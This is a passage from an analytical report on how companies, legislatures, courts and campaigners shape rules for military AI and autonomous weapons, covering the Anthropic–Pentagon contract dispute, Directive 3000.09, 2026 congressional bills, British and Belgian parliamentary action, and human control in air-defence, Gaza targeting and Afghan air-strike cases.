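The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He notes that in three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. A win for Anthropic would make refusing less dangerous for the next company, but it would not bring Anthropic's limits back, because even the California court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier.

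### Did any military rule change?

The dispute coincided with one clear change in internal rules, which went against the companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon could sign a contract that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, but a January 2026 memorandum ordered its officials to insist that contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic's resistance in the autumn may have prompted the order. But the order might well have come anyway, because the same memorandum pushed for faster adoption of AI across the department, and Rosen quotes its statement that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

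That rule governs contracts and doesn't authorise any weapon. The directive on autonomous weapons still required the same approvals after the dispute. But the rule removes a second restraint. If officials loosen the directive, which Rosen points out is internal policy and not a statute, suppliers' terms won't limit how the military uses autonomous weapons.

There is no sign that Anthropic's refusal made any military rule stricter. OpenAI may have got better terms because the Pentagon wanted a quick agreement to show that Anthropic was unreasonable, which would be a real but modest effect of the refusal. The timing is consistent with this, but outsiders cannot tell without the full contract or the offer OpenAI had before the deadline.

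There is also no evidence that Anthropic's refusal changed practice. The Pentagon had said it had no plans to use Claude in the forbidden ways, so Anthropic's limits may never have blocked any use. The refusal did draw attention to how little law there is on the subject, and members of Congress introduced bills in response.

### Should companies set limits on armed forces?

Trump objected that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the people he appoints. A more careful version of this objection is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. If one company may forbid autonomous weapons because it dislikes them, another may forbid the defence of an ally because it sells to the ally's enemy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty in operations when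 it keeps control over lawful uses. His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration, but the worry doesn't depend on who is president, and Ukraine had reason to share it in 2023.

Anthropic replied that it had not tried to set policy. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it stop using Anthropic's products. This is a good answer as long as another company can supply the military, because the government is then free to do what it wants with that company's product. If only one company could supply what the military needed, its terms would amount to a veto. So the more a company's refusal could force the Pentagon to change its rules, the harder that refusal would be to defend.

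Another reply is that suppliers know the limits of their products. Engineers who build an aircraft can say how much weight it can carry without taking over the air force's decisions. Anthropic made the same kind of claim when it said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had little to gain by ignoring it. But a technical limit should end once the product passes its tests, so this reply can't justify a permanent ban or support the company's appeal to its values.

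Thayer concedes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the public argument suggested. It concerns a supplier that wants to keep selling, with conditions, to a military that already relies on its product. A contract could deal with much of this by fixing the permitted uses at the start and guaranteeing a long handover if the two sides fall out. Such a contract would have met Michael's worry about losing Claude in the middle of an operation, but not Hegseth's objection to any supplier having a veto.

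Duffy and Rosen both conclude that limits on military AI should not depend on contracts. Rosen notes that the Pentagon and OpenAI negotiated in a hurry, in private and without congressional oversight. Duffy thinks Congress should set the limits, but observes that by the February deadline it seemed to have contributed only a letter in which four senators asked both sides to keep talking.

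## How outsiders work through parliaments, and who shaped the United States directive

Unlike a supplier, a legislature can write a rule that the military must obey and that a defence secretary can't cancel with a memorandum. Campaigners, companies and foreign governments have no vote on such rules, so they give legislators evidence and proposed wording, and hope that someone on the right committee will use them.

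### How the route works

Few legislators have staff who know much about weapons. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists seldom change anyone's mind and mostly do research and drafting for members who already agree with them. If so, outsiders will achieve most when a sympathetic member already sits on a defence committee.

Outsiders also alert legislators to problems. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) pointed out that Congress rarely inspects government departments and usually waits for someone to complain. Waiting for complaints works badly for autonomous weapons, because the people under attack seldom know whether a person chose them as a target.

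An American law on interrogation shows what outsiders can achieve through a legislature. In September 2005 Human Rights Watch published soldiers' accounts of the abuse of prisoners in Iraq. One of the soldiers, Captain Ian Fishback, had also written to Senator John McCain. Retired generals joined the campaign, and in October, despite a veto threat, the Senate voted 90 to 9 to limit military interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. President George W. Bush signed the law in December but said he would interpret it in line with his powers as commander in chief. The law also left the Army free to change the limits by rewriting the manual.

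Legislators who can't pass a law can demand reports, question ministers or hold back money. The Senate committee's 2026 defence bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would limit the Air Force secretary's travel funds until Congress gets a briefing on a laboratory project. Congress could do the same to a defence secretary who refused to explain a change in the rules on autonomous weapons.

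Foreign governments seldom lobby Congress openly about rules on human control of autonomous weapons. But they control bases and airspace that American forces need, so a senator can cite their likely reaction. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) quotes the view that Congress is responding to "a public and allied concern" about the United States' legal and ethical exposure.

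People who want fewer limits can also work through legislatures. In 2018 Congress set up a commission on AI and national security, whose members included several technology executives. In its final report in 2021, the commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could keep such weapons lawful.

### Who wrote the 2012 directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. A Pentagon working group had drafted it under Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who worked on policy for unmanned systems in the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

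The group's exact start date is unclear, but military planners had raised the question years earlier. In a 2009 plan for drones, the Air Force foresaw machines that could make lethal decisions in combat, but left political and military leaders to settle the legal and ethical questions first. In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as FAS noted. Programme managers were therefore under pressure to build more autonomous systems while the Pentagon had no policy on which ones they could build.

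The directive's stated purpose was to make failures that lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. FAS quotes the directive's list of possible causes, which includes coding errors, jamming, decoys and enemy cyber attacks. American officers had seen such failures in 2003, when Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

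*Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch published with Harvard's human rights clinic two days before Carter signed the directive, argued that machines couldn't reliably tell civilians from fighters and that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what the machines did. It called for a treaty and national laws banning fully autonomous weapons. The directive, by contrast, bans nothing, and most of it covers testing, the design of controls, and who must approve a weapon.

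The two texts do overlap on legal reviews, but this is not evidence of influence, because the Pentagon had required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. Human Rights Watch wanted states to review these weapons early in development, and the directive requires a legal review before development and another before fielding.

The contents, like the dates, therefore suggest that the report didn't shape the directive. Officials may have known the report was coming and hurried to sign the directive so that they had an answer ready, but there is no evidence that they did.

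Other outsiders may have had some influence earlier. The roboticist Noel Sharkey had warned publicly about autonomous weapons since 2007, and in 2010 Philip Alston, a UN investigator, urged governments to take up the subject. Officials working on drone policy probably knew of these warnings, which could have made a written policy seem more urgent. Showing that they had this effect would require drafts or testimony from the working group.

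Human Rights Watch influenced how people read the directive. In April 2013 it described the policy as, in effect, a temporary moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon had not called it one. It also criticised the power to waive the policy.

### What officials changed in 2023

The 2023 revision mostly updated the directive's procedures. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* describes the main changes:

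- Weapons that use AI must follow the Pentagon's AI principles.
- A new working group gathers the information that senior officials need when they review a weapon.
- Offices created since 2012 received duties, including the Chief Digital and AI Office, which must help to write "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles.

The officials who had to approve autonomous weapons kept that power. Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible, gave three reasons for the revision: the growing role of AI, changes in the department's organisation, and the need to clarify the language for readers "both inside and outside the Pentagon". The last reason is a small sign of outside influence, because ten years of public argument had shown how easily people misread the text.

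The AI principles are a better candidate for outside influence on the directive. The Pentagon took them from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers that included technology executives and academics. The board spent 15 months consulting companies, researchers and the public before proposing the principles in October 2019. The Pentagon adopted them four months later and wrote them into the directive in 2023.

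In this case, advisers from outside the military supplied wording that is now in its internal rules. But the Pentagon had chosen them and asked for their proposal, so they were hardly putting pressure on it. Campaigners had no such invitation, and in 2023 the directive still didn't contain their phrase, "meaningful human control".

Congress then required the Defense Department to keep it informed. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the defense secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 added regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on waivers among the notable AI measures in the 2026 act. Officials can still loosen the rules, but these requirements make it harder to do so unnoticed.

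### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. It also requires a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The annual reviews may matter more than the deadline. The Pentagon had left the main text largely unchanged for ten years, but officials who want a looser or stricter rule will now have a chance to propose one every year. The memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" favours those who want a looser one.

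A week later Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). Gallego warned that hasty changes could lead autonomous weapons to kill American troops, or civilians in countries that host American forces. Those countries might then restrict bases or overflights, giving an enemy a reason to cause an accident by tampering with a poorly tested weapon. The letter contains almost none of the campaigners' moral arguments.

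Gallego's letter ends with six questions, including whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff working on civilian harm. He was using allies' power over bases as an argument in Washington without any ally having to threaten to use that power.

Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. He had heard nothing when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter, before the deadline. One senator can't force a reply, and a committee can hold hearings or withhold money only if a majority agrees.

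Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't especially worried about the update, because the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons. His point is fair for weapons that hit their own side, but it is less reassuring about weapons that work as intended and leave people very little to decide.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new directive. If Hegseth had changed the directive by the deadline, he would have had to notify the defence committees by early October, but that notice need not be public. Crediting the delay to Gallego or anyone else would require evidence of what officials had drafted. The Pentagon was also reorganising, which may have occupied the same officials.

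On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's drone programmes together under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to start operating. A new command of this kind needs Congress's approval, which gives legislators something to bargain with. But according to the memorandum, if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

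### The Senate committee's text

In the summer of 2026, members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI. The title of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) points to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as the cause. The timing fits this explanation better than it fits the presidential memorandum, which Trump signed on 5 June, because Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced her bill on 2 June and Senator Mark Kelly introduced his on 4 June. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed also linked their bill to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards, in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026).

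So a refusal that didn't move the Pentagon may have moved Congress. The table shows what became of the main proposals.

| Sponsors | What they wanted | Result in the Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| **Gillibrand, 2 June** | Limits on lethal and nuclear uses, including a ban on AI in nuclear targeting | Some provisions adopted; the targeting ban left out |
| **Kelly, with Suhas Subramanyam in the House, 4 June** | "Ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force | Substantial parts adopted |
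| **Coons and Reed, 8 June** | Human oversight and a manual override | Main basis of the committee's text |
| **Adam Schiff, 8 June** | A clear chain of command; curbs on domestic mass surveillance | Less specific limits on surveillance |
| **Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, 17 July** | Human oversight of intentionally lethal strikes | A House bill, introduced after the committee had finished |

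The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reports a vote of 18 to 9. According to Liang, the Republican majority had agreed to include the Democrats' wording in the draft. This may have been easy because the text also endorses autonomous weapons and creates a command for them.

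Under the draft, the Pentagon must ensure that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang lists what the weapons must have:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough data for operators to monitor the weapon
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

Parts of this are stricter than the directive. A Harpy without a radio link can satisfy the directive if it breaks off when it can't stay within its limits, but it would have trouble meeting a requirement for supervision and manual control. After a disputed strike, the records could also show whether a person or the software had chosen the target.

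The draft still doesn't settle how much human judgment is enough. NOTUS points out that the text doesn't describe what that judgment would look like. The list above doesn't fully answer this, because it covers only what an operator must be able to do. An operator supervising fifty drones could have every control on the list but no time to use them.

Coons and Reed's original bill had another weakness. It required human oversight and an override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). The bill thus treated human control as a remedy for unreliable software, as the Pentagon usually has. Anyone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill would have to oppose the threshold, however high Congress set it.

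Outside groups had asked for more. In April a coalition of faith leaders called on Congress to require meaningful human control, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). In June the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that federal law doesn't clearly stop weapons from choosing and killing people without "real human control". In *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), Schiff's office credited "extensive consultation" with companies, defence experts and humanitarian organisations for his bill.

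Yet the committee chose the Pentagon's phrase, and even the House bill combines the two vocabularies. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) has the campaigners' term, "human control", in its title, but it describes a legal requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill also exempts missile defence. Outsiders helped to put the subject on Congress's agenda, but legislators took the central standard from the military.

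That choice is practical because the Pentagon can hardly object to its own words, and its lawyers have applied them since 2012. But it also means that the main clause would not require the military to change anything. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remain in how Congress's proposals protect civilians.

### Where the bill stood in December

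On 14 July the Senate fell short of the 60 votes it needed to take up the committee's bill, voting 50 to 46 in favor, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own bill on 22 July. Negotiators then worked from the House bill and the Senate committee's draft, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), which released a negotiated text on 8 December. The human-judgment sections therefore reached the negotiations without a vote by the full Senate.

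The House committee released a text the same day. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, called it the final version, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled everything. Negotiators often drop or soften such provisions, so one committee's approval in June doesn't guarantee a place in the final act. On 8 December, Pentagon policy still required human judgment in the use of force, but the law did not.

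Meanwhile, Congress was pressing for more autonomy in military systems. The House committee's text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on "operational autonomy requirements" for unmanned ships and another on autonomous defences against small drones. In October the Center for American Progress was still asking Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), to put strong limits in the bill.

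### What a statute would fix

A statute's main advantage is that it is harder to change. The table compares the current directive with a statute like the Senate committee's draft.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can change it** | The defense secretary or deputy | Both chambers and the president, or Congress over a veto |
| **Waivers** | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need | Only those the law allows |
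| **Routine review** | Every year under NSPM-11 | None needed, unless Congress sets an expiry date |
| **Incidents** | No duty to tell the public | A Pentagon register of failures and near misses, with reports to Congress |
| **If the military breaks it** | Internal discipline | Hearings and funding limits as well; a court case only rarely |

A durable law can become outdated. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology will be out of date within six months. A law that named particular sensors or software would probably become outdated that quickly, but one that required an operator to be able to stop an attack would not, since that requirement doesn't depend on how the weapon works. Horowitz wanted the directive to stay adaptable, but he also thought Congress could make a difference by putting "the centrality of the human" into law.

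If a statute repeats a vague phrase, Pentagon lawyers would still decide what "appropriate" means for each weapon. The interrogation law shows how much a department can change when Congress ties a legal duty to a text the department writes. The Senate draft is less exposed to both risks where it lists specific features than where it relies on the directive's wording.

Enforcement could also fail for lack of money. Under the draft, the Pentagon's office for operational testing must check that these weapons work against enemies who adapt. Liang points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress can restore the money, and its decision would be a good test of how seriously it takes the new duties.

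### Courts and weapons reviews

Courts can make a ministry follow its own procedures more easily than they can change its policy. In 2019 Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British group, won a ruling that ministers had licensed arms for Saudi Arabia without properly assessing whether earlier air strikes had broken the laws of war. The government stopped issuing new licences, made the assessment, and resumed licensing about a year later. American courts are even more reluctant to intervene. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a father's lawsuit to stop the government from killing his son in Yemen, partly because the judge thought such decisions belonged to the president and Congress.

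Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires weapons reviews, which happen earlier, when a ministry can still change a design. The reviewers, usually military lawyers advised by engineers and sometimes doctors, must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. They can reject a weapon or approve it with limits, such as using it only at sea.

Outsiders take no part in a review and seldom learn the result, because states have no duty to publish it. They can still influence the law that the reviewers apply. The ICRC, for example, published a guide to reviews in 2006. A ministry lawyer who accepts the ICRC's view that users must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects could, without any new treaty or statute, reject a munition whose maker can't say where it might strike. A lawyer who reads the law as Russia does would probably approve the same munition.

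Software updates make this check less useful, because an army could review a drone that only follows targets chosen by an operator, then install an update that lets it choose its own. Legislators could close that gap by requiring a new review whenever an update changes how a weapon selects targets. They could also ask how many reviews take place each year and how many end in a rejection or a limit, without learning much about any particular weapon.

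### Britain: a critical report and a mostly unmoved ministry

In January 2023 the House of Lords, Britain's unelected upper chamber, set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. It took evidence from officials, academics, arms companies and campaigners, and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, that December. The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to use. It also wanted Britain to lead an international effort to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

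The government replied in February 2024. It agreed that people must stay responsible for the use of force, but this was already its policy. It declined to adopt a definition, arguing that one could complicate international talks. It repeated that people would keep political control of nuclear weapons, but didn't accept a ban on AI in the surrounding systems. The government conceded very little to the Lords committee, which can demand a reply but can't force ministers to act.

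The Ministry of Defence issued its instruction on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. The instruction requires military organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, to assess ethical risks, and to send the riskiest projects to more senior officials. These internal rules cover design as well as use, as the committee had wanted.

But the ministry had announced its ethical principles in 2022 and was already preparing the instruction when the committee reported. The inquiry may have sharpened parts of it or made delay more embarrassing. Comparing drafts from before and after December 2023 could show whether it did. The finished rules still call for "appropriate human oversight", which is closer to the ministry's earlier language than to the committee's demand for human control.

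In January 2025 other British legislators, members of the House of Commons Defence Committee, pushed in the opposite direction, urging the ministry to adopt AI faster. A minister could satisfy both reports with his existing policy by promising to be both ambitious and responsible.

### Belgium: a resolution without an order

In December 2017 Belgian AI researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The following July the Chamber of Representatives, Belgium's lower house of parliament, passed a resolution that went much further than the Lords had. It asked the government to work for a global ban on "killer robots" and fully automated armed drones, and to make sure that Belgian forces never used killer robots in military operations.

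The resolution did not bind the government, and two years later Belgium was still not on the campaigners' list of thirty states that supported a ban. By November 2026 it was one of the seven states leading the push for a CCW protocol, so its declared policy had moved towards what parliament had asked for. But this was eight years after the resolution, and by then many governments whose parliaments had not passed one had moved the same way.

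There is no public sign that the Belgian military issued an order to carry out the part of the resolution about its own forces. One practical difficulty is that the resolution left the definition of a killer robot to international talks. Belgian frigates carried the Goalkeeper, a gun that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. Parliament almost certainly didn't mean to ban the Goalkeeper, but an officer drafting an order would have had to decide which weapons the ban covered. Since 2002, Belgium has had a military commission that reviews the legality of new weapons, and it could have applied a definition if the government had given it one.

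The table separates what legislators asked for from what governments and militaries did.

| | What legislators asked for | Declared policy | Internal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Britain, 2023** | A definition; human control from design to use; AI kept out of nuclear command | Human responsibility reaffirmed; definition refused | Officers responsible for AI, risk assessments, "appropriate human oversight" |
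| **Belgium, 2018** | A global ban; no use by Belgian forces | Joint lead for a binding protocol by 2026 | No known order |
| **United States, 2026** | Human judgment in law; override, records and incident reports | Faster adoption of AI | Directive of 2023, with a rewrite overdue |

The Belgian parliament had earlier gone beyond resolutions and banned other weapons by law. In 1995 it made Belgium the first country to outlaw anti-personnel mines, after a campaign by the Belgian branch of Handicap International, and the army destroyed its stockpile within about two years. In 2006 it also banned cluster munitions, two years before the international treaty banning them. Mines and cluster munitions were easy to identify, but to ban autonomous weapons, parliament would first have to decide whether the definition includes the Goalkeeper.

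## Whether written rules change what operators do

Whether a defence secretary or a parliament writes a rule on human control, engineers, testers, instructors and commanders must put it into effect before it reaches operators. They can all follow the rule as written and still leave the operator with too little time or information to judge a target.

### From the directive to the screen

Suppose a ministry orders that a person approve every shot by a new air-defence battery. Engineers can meet the order by adding an approval button. If the radar detects an aircraft fifteen seconds before the last chance to fire, and the software takes ten seconds to classify it, the operator has five seconds to decide. A longer-range radar would allow more time, but the order doesn't require one.

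Testers then check that the button works and that the missiles hit their targets, but they may never try the battery with a tired crew and an impatient commander. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of AI models reveal little about how people use them under time pressure in a military hierarchy. Such tests also miss over-reliance on the software and the gradual loss of operators' skills.

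An army can easily certify training by counting who finished the course, but a little knowledge of AI may do harm. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, while those who knew slightly more were the most likely to rely on it too much. The participants were not soldiers, but a short course might well leave operators in the second group.

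Rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire, can change how much the operator decides without any change to the weapon. If a commander tells crews to treat every unidentified aircraft as hostile, someone still presses the button, but the commander has made most of the decision to fire in advance.

The operator sees a symbol marked as a threat, often with no explanation. An article in Small Wars Journal proposes that legal reviews set realistic minimum times for assessing a target. It also argues that an operator who can't say why the software recommended a target can't validate it. In defence against fast missiles, any realistic minimum would be too long for an operator to approve each target individually, so the ministry would have to defend automatic fire openly instead of describing a five-second veto as human control.

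### What happened to air-defence crews

Air defence is the best place to see how this works, because its crews have shared decisions with computers for decades. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues 28 air-defence systems, a type of weapon that at least 89 militaries use. It finds that operators gradually moved from controlling these weapons to supervising them, and examines several disasters in detail.

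In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado. In automatic mode, a Patriot can fire by itself unless an operator stops it within a few seconds. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army had become so confident in this mode that it cut its crews' training and used less experienced soldiers. The software mistook the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar, and the aircraft did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. The Army already knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft. The officer who made the decision was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training.

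Ten days later, Patriots shot down an American F-18. The two friendly aircraft accounted for two of the system's eleven engagements in the invasion.

After these deaths the rules changed, and Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from the air force before they could fire. According to John Hawley, an Army psychologist with long experience of the system, this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. The Army therefore gave up military capability for more control. But it did so after its weapon had killed American and British airmen, and campaigners can't exert that kind of pressure.

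People made the decisions aboard the cruiser USS *Vincennes* when it shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 on board. American commanders had loosened the rules of engagement in the Gulf a year earlier, after an Iraqi attack on another ship killed 37 sailors. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced combat system. Its crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, when their displays showed it climbing. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American plane landing elsewhere, which probably caused the mistake. The captain fired four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar.

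The USS *Sides*, a frigate near the *Vincennes*, had the same radar data but no Aegis, and its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter. The comparison suggests that more automation can make judgment worse, though the *Vincennes* was also exchanging fire with Iranian boats. The Navy spent seven years studying what had gone wrong and redesigned the displays.

In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran with a Tor-M1 missile system. By Iran's account, the operator tried to get authorisation but couldn't reach his superiors, and had about ten seconds to decide. If this is true, Iranian forces had a procedure for human approval, but it failed when communications broke down.

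From these cases, Bode and Watts conclude that operators need three things besides a way to abort: an understanding of how the system chooses targets and where it goes wrong, enough knowledge of the surroundings, and the capacity to question the system's output. Disasters show how control can fail but not how often it does, since nobody publishes the cases in which a crew correctly overruled the computer. More human involvement would not always help, either. An essay in War on the Rocks cites ships' self-defence systems as a case where keeping a person in the loop can work worse than leaving them out.

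### How routine use sets a standard

Few governments see a problem with air defence, which worries the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), they argue that militaries create standards of acceptable force by using weapons, outside both international law and public debate. If crews have spent thirty years with a few seconds to veto a computer's decision, officers come to regard a few seconds as adequate control. Diplomats may then agree on a phrase such as "appropriate human judgment" when militaries have already settled what it means in practice.

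The talks in Geneva offer some support for this. Singapore objected to a general rule that people must be able to intervene throughout. Its objection relied on air defence, a familiar type of weapon that gives operators very little time to use a veto.

Loitering munitions such as the Harpy may be setting another precedent. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) covers 24 of them. People usually approve their attacks, but according to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, the munitions appear able to use force without approval. An army can therefore buy a munition under a policy that requires human approval and later change the policy without changing the weapon. Bode and Watts (2023) argue that legally binding rules are urgently needed for this reason.

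The argument about practice is plausible but hard to test. Crews may have less time because missiles got faster, not because anyone's idea of adequate control changed. The Patriot case also shows that a military can move back towards more control. Bode and Watts would answer that the Army changed its procedures after 2003 without asking whether the automation itself was wise, which is true as far as the public record shows.

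### Human approval in Gaza

The best-known accounts of people approving targets proposed by software come from Israel's war in Gaza. The systems involved were decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. Lavender, the most controversial system, rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. Officers approved the names, and pilots or other personnel carried out the strikes.

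Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, for an April 2024 article. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. By their account, officers knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases, but often spent only around 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. An article on Just Security cites such reports as an example of over-reliance, in which operators treat a recommendation almost as if a person had already made the decision.

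The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the software as a tool for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides therefore agree that a person approved the targets but disagree about how much that person did. No outsider has seen records that would settle the disagreement. The testimony is detailed and the officers had little to gain, but six people can't show how the whole army worked or how many strikes began with Lavender.

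Criticism of Lavender had little visible effect on the approval procedure, and there is no public sign that officers have since had to spend longer on each name. The officers told +972 that the army had already stopped producing junior militants as targets in bulk for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. If so, the publicity that followed the article can't have caused the change, but pressure from the United States, which supplied many of the bombs, may have. The army also wanted to save munitions, according to one officer, and the software had become less useful because most of Gaza's people had left their homes.

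### Limits on air strikes in Afghanistan

The closest measured case of pressure changing conduct in war comes from Afghanistan. In 2009, while the UN was counting civilian deaths, NATO commanders there restricted air strikes that could kill civilians. The case does not concern software or autonomous weapons.

The restrictions followed a series of disastrous air strikes. In August 2008, a strike in Herat province killed 92 civilians, according to AOAV's *Air power in Afghanistan* (2014). Type Investigations (2013) traces two military directives of September 2008 to that strike, and another of July 2009 to a strike in Farah province. General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, issued the July directive. It limited air strikes on homes and required troops to break off a fight with the Taliban if pursuing them would mean calling in air strikes or artillery that endangered civilians, the Los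 Angeles Times (2009) reported. Troops could still do what they needed to defend themselves.

The table gives the UN mission's counts of civilians killed by air attacks of the international and Afghan government forces.

| | Civilians killed | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| **2008** | 552 | – |
| **2009** | 359 | −35% |
| **2010** | 171 | −52% |

The 2010 figure comes from UNAMA (2011), the UN mission, which noted that pro-government forces had used aircraft much more that year. Fewer flights therefore can't explain the fall. The half-year figures are also consistent with the directive having reduced deaths. *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) gives a UN count of 200 deaths from 40 air strikes in what appears to be the first half of 2009, before McChrystal's order. *A Miscarriage of Civilian Protection?* (Lawyers, Guns & Money) reports that such deaths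 were 64% lower in the first half of 2010 than a year earlier.

But deaths had already been falling before July 2009. The directives of September 2008 may explain the earlier fall, or 2008 may have been an unusually bad year, since the Herat strike alone accounted for about a sixth of that year's deaths. One bad decision could also outweigh months of restraint. In September 2009, two months after McChrystal's order, an air strike on hijacked fuel tankers in Kunduz killed 142 people.

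Other things changed at the same time. Tens of thousands more American troops arrived in 2009 and 2010, which gave commanders more ways to fight without bombing but also led to more battles. Insurgents relied increasingly on roadside bombs. *Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2019) found that civilian casualties caused by NATO forces fell over time, but not consistently across regions and tactics. Close air support still caused the largest share of those deaths from 2010 to 2013. Even so, total civilian deaths in the war rose in the first half of 2010.

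Despite these doubts, the order probably reduced deaths from air strikes. It was specific, it came from the commander of the forces it restricted, and recorded deaths fell sharply while the use of aircraft increased.

Outsiders deserve much less of the credit than the sequence of events suggests. *From Principle to Practice*, a case study of American strategy in Afghanistan, concludes that the military made serious efforts to reduce the risk to civilians only when its own doctrine called for winning the population's support. Steady demands from political and humanitarian groups for more transparency and accountability had little immediate effect. McChrystal's own reason was military, and he warned against "winning tactical victories—but suffering strategic defeats" by killing civilians. A later study funded by the US Air Force supported him. According to Time's *McChrystal's Rules Helped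 Reduce Attacks, Study Says*, districts where NATO forces caused civilian casualties had an average of six more violent clashes over the next six weeks than similar districts.

Still, outsiders helped make civilian deaths a military problem. Afghan leaders protested after major strikes, and when NATO's first accounts were wrong or incomplete, UN staff and journalists established how many people had died. The pressure worked because commanders needed Afghan support. A military that doesn't need the goodwill of the people it is bombing would have less reason to respond.

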